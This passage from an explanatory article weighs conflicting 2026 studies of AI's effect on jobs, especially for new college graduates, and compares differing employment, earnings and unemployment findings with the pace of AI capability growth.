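Both companies sell the products they are measuring. Low coverage implies that a large market remains, and a forecast of reorganized jobs is easier to defend to lawmakers than one of lost jobs. But neither report is simply advertising. Anthropic's finding of no clear rise in unemployment is in tension with the 2025 warning by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. OpenAI's first two groups, in which employment might shrink, together make up 42% of jobs.

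### The graduates of 2026

Results from autumn 2026 mostly concern new college graduates, and they conflict. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, rated each college major by the occupations its graduates used to enter, then tracked how graduates fared as ChatGPT and similar tools spread. Rating majors instead of jobs has the advantage of including people who never get into the exposed occupation. In the version the US Census Bureau published in September, initial employment of the most exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. Part of the loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, identified as retail and food service.

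Unemployment figures show no such break. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey through August 2026. Because unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 always rises in summer, they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. The graduates' unemployment rate had not spiked or risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

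A computer science graduate who works in a restaurant counts as a loss in the Census study's earnings figures but doesn't raise the unemployment rate, because she is employed. The studies also use different baselines. If AI had been making jobs harder to get since 2023, most of the summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison were already affected, so a steady effect would not appear as a sudden jump.

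The Census result conflicts more directly with another finding by Frank and colleagues, who read university syllabi and found that graduates with more AI-exposed coursework had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also had higher starting pay. But the pay figures are estimates based largely on job title and employer, and the sample excludes anyone who had not started a job within three years. The Census study is more likely to capture graduates who did badly, although it also dates the change to late 2022, so the interest-rate problem applies to it too. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed judged that AI had reduced demand for some positions.

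### How fast the effects have come

Molla wrote in July 2023 that the disruption would take years, and for workers as a whole it has been slow. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the ADP sample grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The shortfall among young workers had reached 15% by July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, so if AI is responsible, the disruption has been quicker for people starting out.

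The technology has improved much faster than either number has changed. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it would have doubled six times between the end of the Danish records and the end of the payroll data, a 64-fold increase. The Danish result is therefore good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but weak evidence about today's AI agents. However, the young workers' gap grew by only four points in the last 11 months of payroll data, so employment isn't changing as fast as capability. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces use AI for its effect on new graduates to be visible, and their data for that year cover only the summer.
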